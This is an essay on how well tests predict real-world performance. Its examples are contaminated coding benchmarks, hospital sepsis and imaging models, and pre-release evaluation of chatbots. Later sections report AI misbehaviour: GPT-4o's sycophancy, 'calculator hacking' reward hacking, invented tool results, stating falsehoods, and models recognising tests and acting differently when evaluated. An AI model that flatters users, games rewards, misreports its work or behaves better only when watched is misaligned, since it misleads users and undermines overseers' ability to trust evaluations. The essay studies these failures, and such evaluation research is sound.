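OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Software agents supervised by a researcher flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers' count is right, the best-scoring model must have passed some of the broken tasks, amounting to at least 14% of all tasks. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete solutions. Others had an unstated requirement that a model could meet only by guessing it or having seen it before.

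*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that nobody should publish a ranking of coding models without an audit trail. The trail would include checks for leaks, a list of the hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

### Leaks and rankings

If contamination raised every model's score by five points, all the scores would be wrong but the ranking would still be right. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that inflated scores need not change the order of a leaderboard, but that overlap with the training data affects some models more than others.

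*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a large difference of this kind. The researchers gave four base models (models that have had only pretraining) a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, and let them keep writing after the answer. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same style. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with the benchmark's own next questions, in order and with the official answers, including a spelling mistake. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K.

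The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. ERNIE would keep its lead if it could have earned about 70% of the points it lost without memorisation. That is quite possible, since the two models with few leaks averaged nearly 80 on the same benchmarks. The experiment therefore does not show whether ERNIE is the best or the worst of the four, and only a test on questions that none of them has seen could show this.

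New questions may be harder or easier than the originals, as the rebuilt ImageNet showed. The same researchers retested two finished models on 89 coding tasks whose requirements or starting code had been slightly changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. Familiarity with the original tasks is a likely cause of the drops, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder, and these scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

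## Clinical prediction models tested in other hospitals

Medicine has the longest record of external validation, which means testing a model on patients from another place or time. Researchers can then compare the result with the developer's figure. Most of these studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, regardless of the alarm threshold or how rare the disease is.

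### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the patient's organs. About a third of the people who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but early symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large seller of medical-records software, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and gave its AUC as 0.76 to 0.83.

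*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and measured an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, of which only 843 involved sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. In most of those 843 stays, doctors had given antibiotics promptly anyway, so the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

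Epic replied in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that Michigan's threshold was low, which suits a team willing to check many patients. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more cases, and its AUC would have been the same. The objection about tuning is stronger, because the study didn't test a tuned version.

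### What the developer's figure measured

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says that the two sides defined sepsis differently. He did not think that Epic had miscalculated. Epic took its labels from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

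The timing matters because the model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders them, the risk score rises, and the model then gets credit for agreeing with the doctor. A later study at Michigan measured the effect on about 77,000 patients, as University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports:

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
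| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

New test data would not have exposed the flaw if it were still scored over the whole hospital stay, just as new data would not have exposed the blood-pressure model's reliance on patients' prescriptions.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that each hospital can retrain on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it:

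| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

This time the results supported Epic's reported AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version fell below that range only at Michigan, by 0.01. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four health systems. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

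Most of the alarms are still false because sepsis is rare. Of 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 18 develop it. The model catches 11 of them and also flags about 43 of the other 982. That false-alarm rate is low, but it still produces about four false alarms for every true one. Thresholds also differ too much between hospitals for one to safely copy another's. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

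The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against using the score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. When they are included, the alarm gave useful warning in about 42% of cases.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, object to the usual way of computing the AUC for a model that makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. Researchers commonly take one score per patient. In this study, that was the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never got it, from the whole stay. Half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm.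 False alarms early in a sepsis patient's stay did not count.

This way of scoring patients gave an AUC of 0.86 on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When Tuttle and colleagues instead scored predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions, but their AUCs fell only to between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. The Boston hospitals had not retrained the model, which may explain part of the difference. A nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert needs the AUC for individual predictions, but the headline figure is usually the one for patients.

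### X-rays that give away the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A model trained on X-rays from both had an AUC of 0.93 on held-out X-rays from the same two places and 0.82 on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

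The hospitals' different pneumonia rates explain much of the fall. The model scored 0.93 on held-out X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai together, but only 0.73 on the NIH's alone and 0.81 on Mount Sinai's alone. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1% of the NIH's. In the combined data, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital would have had an AUC of 0.86.

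A neural network can easily identify where an X-ray was taken. One trained to do this correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from two places, partly by using the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. It usually didn't need the markers, because most small regions of an image were enough to identify the source.

To check that the pneumonia models exploited this, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients that differed in how unevenly pneumonia was spread between the two hospitals:

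| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on its own held-out data, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. Chance could explain the decline in the last column, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but it could not explain the gap between the two columns in the lower rows.

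Models trained at a single hospital lost performance less consistently. Zech and colleagues found no significant drop in two of the study's five comparisons, both involving Indiana, but they had so few cases there that they could easily have missed one.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the photographs away for grading, which can take ten weeks. Google built a system that grades the photographs in minutes with more than 90% accuracy. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system.

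The system rejected poor-quality photographs, which is safer than guessing. But the nurses saw dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and it rejected more than a fifth of their pictures, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected pictures had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each picture, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

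Rejected photographs do not count as errors in an accuracy figure. If the model rejects a fifth of the photographs and is correct on 90% of the rest, only 72% of all photographs lead to a correct result that day. An earlier validation on about 25,000 Thai photographs included only gradable ones, so it could not have shown how often the model would reject photographs.

The model may have been as accurate as promised on the images it accepted. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease in a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand, where a system gave immediate results and specialists checked every image. Other products have done worse. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* reports that algorithms from five companies fell short of their makers' claims when researchers tested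 them on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans.

### What a better test set could have caught

A held-out test set can show that a model performs worse on some kinds of patients if it includes those patients and evaluators score them separately. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital system and found an AUC of 0.89. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. A hospital that ran the model only on such patients would see an AUC well below the overall 0.89.

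Testing can also reveal a model's dependence on particular equipment, but only with data from elsewhere. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their X-rays apart with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising the scanner, and the gain would also appear in tests on new patients from the same hospital. The retinal models that differed only by random seed likewise performed differently from one another on images from a camera missing from their training data.

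More data does not help when the label doesn't represent the disease well. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same patients against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition behind US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 with the one used to train the model, and 0.85 with the one designed for public-health surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. Testing on a held-out set can't show which definition is right, because doctors have to judge that by reviewing the charts, and they may disagree.

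Once in use, a sepsis alert can affect the labels used to evaluate it. The definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts both orders for a patient with some other organ problem, it can count as correct. The researchers acknowledge this, but the effect was probably small because sepsis rates did not change when the new version was introduced. The definition also excludes patients with sepsis who were never treated.

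Test data can reveal some workflow problems. Unfiltered photographs from the Thai clinics would have revealed the rejection rate, but not the slow internet. Tuttle and colleagues used recorded data to simulate silencing the alarm for eight hours after it sounds, a common remedy for too many alerts. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later true ones. Recorded data can't show how nurses will respond after many false alarms in a shift.

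### How far performance usually falls

The first version of Epic's model is an extreme case. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 studies that tested intensive-care models on outside data. The AUC fell by 0.037 on average (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.052), and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.13 to 0.20.

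The change in a model's performance on new data varies widely. In radiology, the 2022 review *Radiology artificial intelligence* found an average fall of 6% across 77 comparisons, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% on another hospital's scans, and a speech model whose AUC dropped from 0.98 to 0.78 on unfamiliar recordings.

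Some reviews find almost no difference on average between internal and external tests. For models that predict the course of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (2025) gives an average AUC of 0.83 in internal tests and 0.87 in external ones. But only 6 of its 30 studies ran both kinds of test, so the two averages mostly describe different models. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026) reports that models detected 92% of lupus cases in studies with internal tests only and 90% in studies with external ones. But its prediction interval, the range in which a new external study's result should fall, runs from 32% to 99%, so a hospital about to adopt a lupus model learns little from the average.

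Published figures probably understate the typical fall in performance, because developers choose most of the tests. Whittle, Legha and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement*, examined 287 studies of cancer prediction models published over two months in 2023. Only 31% included any external validation, and only three of the 287 tested an existing model without also developing a new one. Wong, Otles and colleagues did a study of this rarer kind, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model.

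### Trials that measure what happens to patients

A model can rank patients accurately by risk without helping any of them, if doctors already knew who was at risk or nobody acts on the alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that their study was not designed to show whether the new sepsis model saves lives. MIT Technology Review noted that, in 2020, the European and American rules for approving such tools focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require developers to show that patients did better.

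*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (2025) describes a study by Boussina and colleagues that compared patients before and after emergency departments introduced a different sepsis model, which alerted nurses. The in-hospital death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points. That is a large benefit if the model caused it, but staffing, treatment and the mix of patients can also change over time.

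In 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published a randomised trial of a sepsis model in an emergency department. When the model flagged a patient, the doctors and a pharmacist were randomly either shown the warning or not. Patients whose warnings were shown received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital. The pharmacist may have contributed as much to the improvement as the model, because the trial tested them together.

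## Language models before and after release

A hospital that buys a prediction model usually has to run its own study to find out how well it works, but a company that offers a chatbot already has records of what the model wrote. The company can therefore compare its tests before release with the model's behaviour afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such evidence, some of it after their own mistakes.

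### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an updated version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) treats this behaviour as unpleasant and also as a safety problem.

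Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared data sets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new version.

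The only warning came from OpenAI's least formal check, in which experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said this model felt slightly off, but they worried mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

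The flattery was a failure even by the standards of conventional software, because it broke a written requirement. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI had not turned this rule into a test.

The A/B test was a poor substitute, since people tend to like being agreed with. The update's training also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Training therefore pushed the model towards replies that earn a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then used thumbs-up ratings as evidence of quality.

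OpenAI writes that many people were also now asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a priority. A flattering answer could do far more harm to somebody thinking of stopping their medication than to somebody asking about spreadsheets.

OpenAI released an update that had good scores even though a few testers felt uneasy about it, and later called that the wrong decision. This is easier to see in hindsight, because testers may also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens.

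### Withdrawing a model instead of repairing it

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI was sure something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

When the archive clerk reports that next_date mishandles the year 1900, a programmer can add the missing leap-year rule and leave the rest of the code alone. OpenAI had no faulty line to correct, so it withdrew the whole update, including the parts meant to improve the model's memory and give it fresher data. Its change to the system prompt was the closest it came to a local repair, but the system prompt applies to every conversation, including those that had no problem.

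Teams that write conventional software also withdraw bad releases first and investigate later. They can then compare the old and new code to look for the change that caused the problem. OpenAI's update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. A week after the release, the company's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part" in the problem once they were combined.

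OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process, much as a programmer adds a regression test after finding a bug. It also promised to let concerns that are hard to quantify block a release even when the metrics look good. The new tests should catch another sycophantic update, but they don't help with kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

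OpenAI researchers have since tried a method that depends less on such a list. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate how an unreleased model will behave by giving it real conversations that people had with an earlier one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
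2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. For each known kind, fix the instructions for a grader (another language model) and count the replies that it flags. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Because the sample is random, it approximates an operational profile that people have already supplied, so nobody has to invent situations where the model might misbehave. A person or program still has to recognise the misbehaviour in the replies.

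The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine involved misaligned actions, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the rates cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

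Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, before the model's release. In April, after the release but before looking at the results, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. The main figures come from the April forecasts. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with an existing OpenAI evaluation made up of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For nine categories, both methods could predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common from one model to the next. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 92% of cases and the existing evaluation in 54%.

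Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 out of 13, and the two methods differed in only five cases, three of which concerned extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts about extremism, so the score was zero each time and indicated neither a rise nor a fall. The real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

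The simulation can also forecast the rate itself, which a set of difficult prompts can't do directly. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The correlation is high partly because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so forecasts that are wrong by a factor of three can still rank them roughly correctly.

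A developer could also simply assume that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was slightly worse. The table gives some of its successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
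|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Invented tool results (first row) became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. But it was less accurate than the old rate on untrue statements, and that loss was slightly larger than its gain over the old rate on tool results, so the two categories almost cancelled out in the average. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining shortfall.

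Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the old rate hard to improve on as a prediction. The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This is a fair defence of the method, but a developer can't know before release which categories will change, and so can't know when to trust the simulation over the old rate.

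The simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts is also less certain than the registration suggests. After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two errors in their analysis, and each correction made their method look worse. The simulation still beat the rate estimates based on difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmatory.

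Of the six rows, the one on emotional dependence is closest to the GPT-4o case, and its forecast was too low by a factor of three. None of the 20 categories is specifically for sycophancy. The audit in the third step might have detected GPT-4o's flattery, but nobody has reported running it on that update.

A forecast can also match the outcome when both numbers are wrong, because the same grader produces both. If a grader misses half of all harassment cases, both rates are half what they should be, but they still agree. For misaligned actions, the grader often relies on the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, and Google's accident with Gemini 4 shows how misleading that reasoning can become.

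### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model sometimes uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Asked for 17% of 2,340, it might type the calculation into the browser, get 397.8, and present the answer as something it had looked up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing what the developers wanted.

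The answer may well be correct, so a test that checks only answers would not reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, which OpenAI had not been tracking when it released the model. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT's traffic over the whole period. They treat the finding as limited evidence that the audit works, because it is a single example and the behaviour was fairly common.

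The simulation then predicted that the same behaviour would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For a chatbot that writes 100 million replies a day, that means 35,200 cases a day instead of the predicted 1,700. Assuming that the rate had not changed from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only three.

To find out why, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This let them split each error in two:

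forecast / real rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)

The first fraction compares the same model in the same replay system on two sets of conversations, so it measures only the effect of changed traffic. The second compares the replay system with the real product, using the same model and traffic. With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed traffic can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error, and the replay system must account for a factor of at least eight.

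This surprised the researchers, and it is partly good news, because engineers can improve a replay system more easily than they can predict what people will ask. They suspect the main fault was that their software generated replies differently from ChatGPT, and they have since changed this. The effect of traffic may not stay small, though. The models came out months apart and did similar jobs, and Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result when a new model can do things its predecessor could not.

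In a typical category, the real rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may have caused some of that variation. A developer who compares a forecast with two weeks of real traffic, as in the GPT-5.4 study, is therefore comparing it with a rate that keeps changing.

### Simulating what the tools return

Replay is harder for agents, which edit files and send network requests as well as write replies. A single job can involve hundreds of such actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. A developer can't let an unreleased model repeat the job on live systems, because it might do the damage that the test was supposed to predict.

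Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 jobs that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. To make the responses more realistic, they gave the simulating model the record of the original job, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses, and read-only access to network services.

They then showed pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, to a third model and asked which was real. It mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is no better than guessing. Realistic transcripts can still give the wrong misbehaviour rate, but when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's jobs with GPT-5.4, the rates were close to the real ones.

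Outsiders have no access to a company's conversations, so the researchers also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Using 100,000 of its conversations, they correctly predicted in 63.9% of comparisons which of two models would misbehave more, where guessing would give 50%. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. This is better than one might expect from conversations that old. Public data like this could give outside evaluators a rough check on a company's figures.

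### Failures that the sample misses

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, it would happen ten times a day. By the rule of three, a developer needs to simulate 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and must then recognise it in the audit.

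Recognising a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of GPT-5.4 would find any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. After allowing for chance and for up to ten different new behaviours, they calculated that they could rule out only behaviours more common than 2.9 in 100,000. If the model gave 100 million replies a day, a slightly rarer behaviour could occur 2,800 times a day without the audit having detected it.

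Developers can find rarer failures by sampling unevenly. If a failure occurs only in conversations about medicines, and these make up 1% of the total, a developer can replay only those conversations, see the failure 100 times as often, and divide the measured rate by 100 to estimate the overall rate. This depends on guessing correctly where the failures are. It also does not help with failures that only a new ability makes possible, since old conversations may never call for that ability.

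Erik Jones and colleagues described another approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Most requests have some tiny chance of producing a harmful reply, even if a test never produces one. A developer can calculate the chance of a particular harmful text by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each of its tokens. The developer then has to estimate how high that chance will be for the worst request when millions of people use the model.

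The method extrapolates from the worst requests in the sample. If p is the chance of a harmful reply to the worst of n requests, the statistics of extreme values suggest that −ln(−ln p) should rise in a straight line as ln n increases. In simpler terms, if p is one in 10ᵏ, then each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose that a developer tests 1,000 requests and the worst has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful text, so k is 6. The tenth-worst, which is about as bad as the worst in a typical batch of 100, has a chance of one in a billion, so k is 9. The factor is therefore two-thirds, and the forecast continues as follows:

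| Number of requests | Chance of harm from the worst one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have recorded no harmful reply, but the forecast for a million requests includes one that produces a harmful reply about 1 in 60 times it is sent. This forecast is fairly sensitive to the slope of the line. With a factor of three-quarters instead of two-thirds, the rate would be 1 in 340.

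Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict when harmful behaviour would emerge at up to 1,000 times the number of requests tested. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power. The method can forecast much further than the rule of three because it uses how close the model came to failing, not just whether it failed. But forecasting this far depends on the line staying straight and on real requests resembling the tested ones, and the developer has to specify the harmful behaviour beforehand.

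### Models that recognise a test

The discussion so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test, but on the road emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test measured the exhaust correctly, but the result did not apply to ordinary driving.

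Language models can tell many tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave finished GPT-5.2 transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. The copies correctly labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary evaluations, and they mislabeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the mistakes involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

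These figures show that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not how often it thinks about this while doing the task. The alignment evaluations test whether a model will deceive or cheat. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. Simulated deployment stayed within a factor of 2.6 of real use on each of the study's measures of test recognition, which is a strong argument for testing on real conversations.

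The counts of what GPT-5.2 wrote depend on the model putting its suspicions into words. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better because of it. In the Volkswagen case, researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, made a similar comparison for AI agents at OpenAI, using long tasks in which an agent must decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real situations,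 whereas the Volkswagen cars had performed better in tests than on the road.

Telling a model what an evaluation measured changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. Merely telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. For example, an agent might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and ignore a warning that it would have obeyed in real use. Its test score would then make it look more dangerous than it is.

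More worryingly, there is some evidence that a model may behave differently when told it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

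peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers a single task, on which the model was known to cheat, and a single added line, which peralice picked as the most telling change from an earlier post. The added line also told the model what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the stated purpose matters more than the word "evaluation". Still, 34% and 7% are both honest measurements of one model on one task, and a developer who had only the second would think the model much better behaved.

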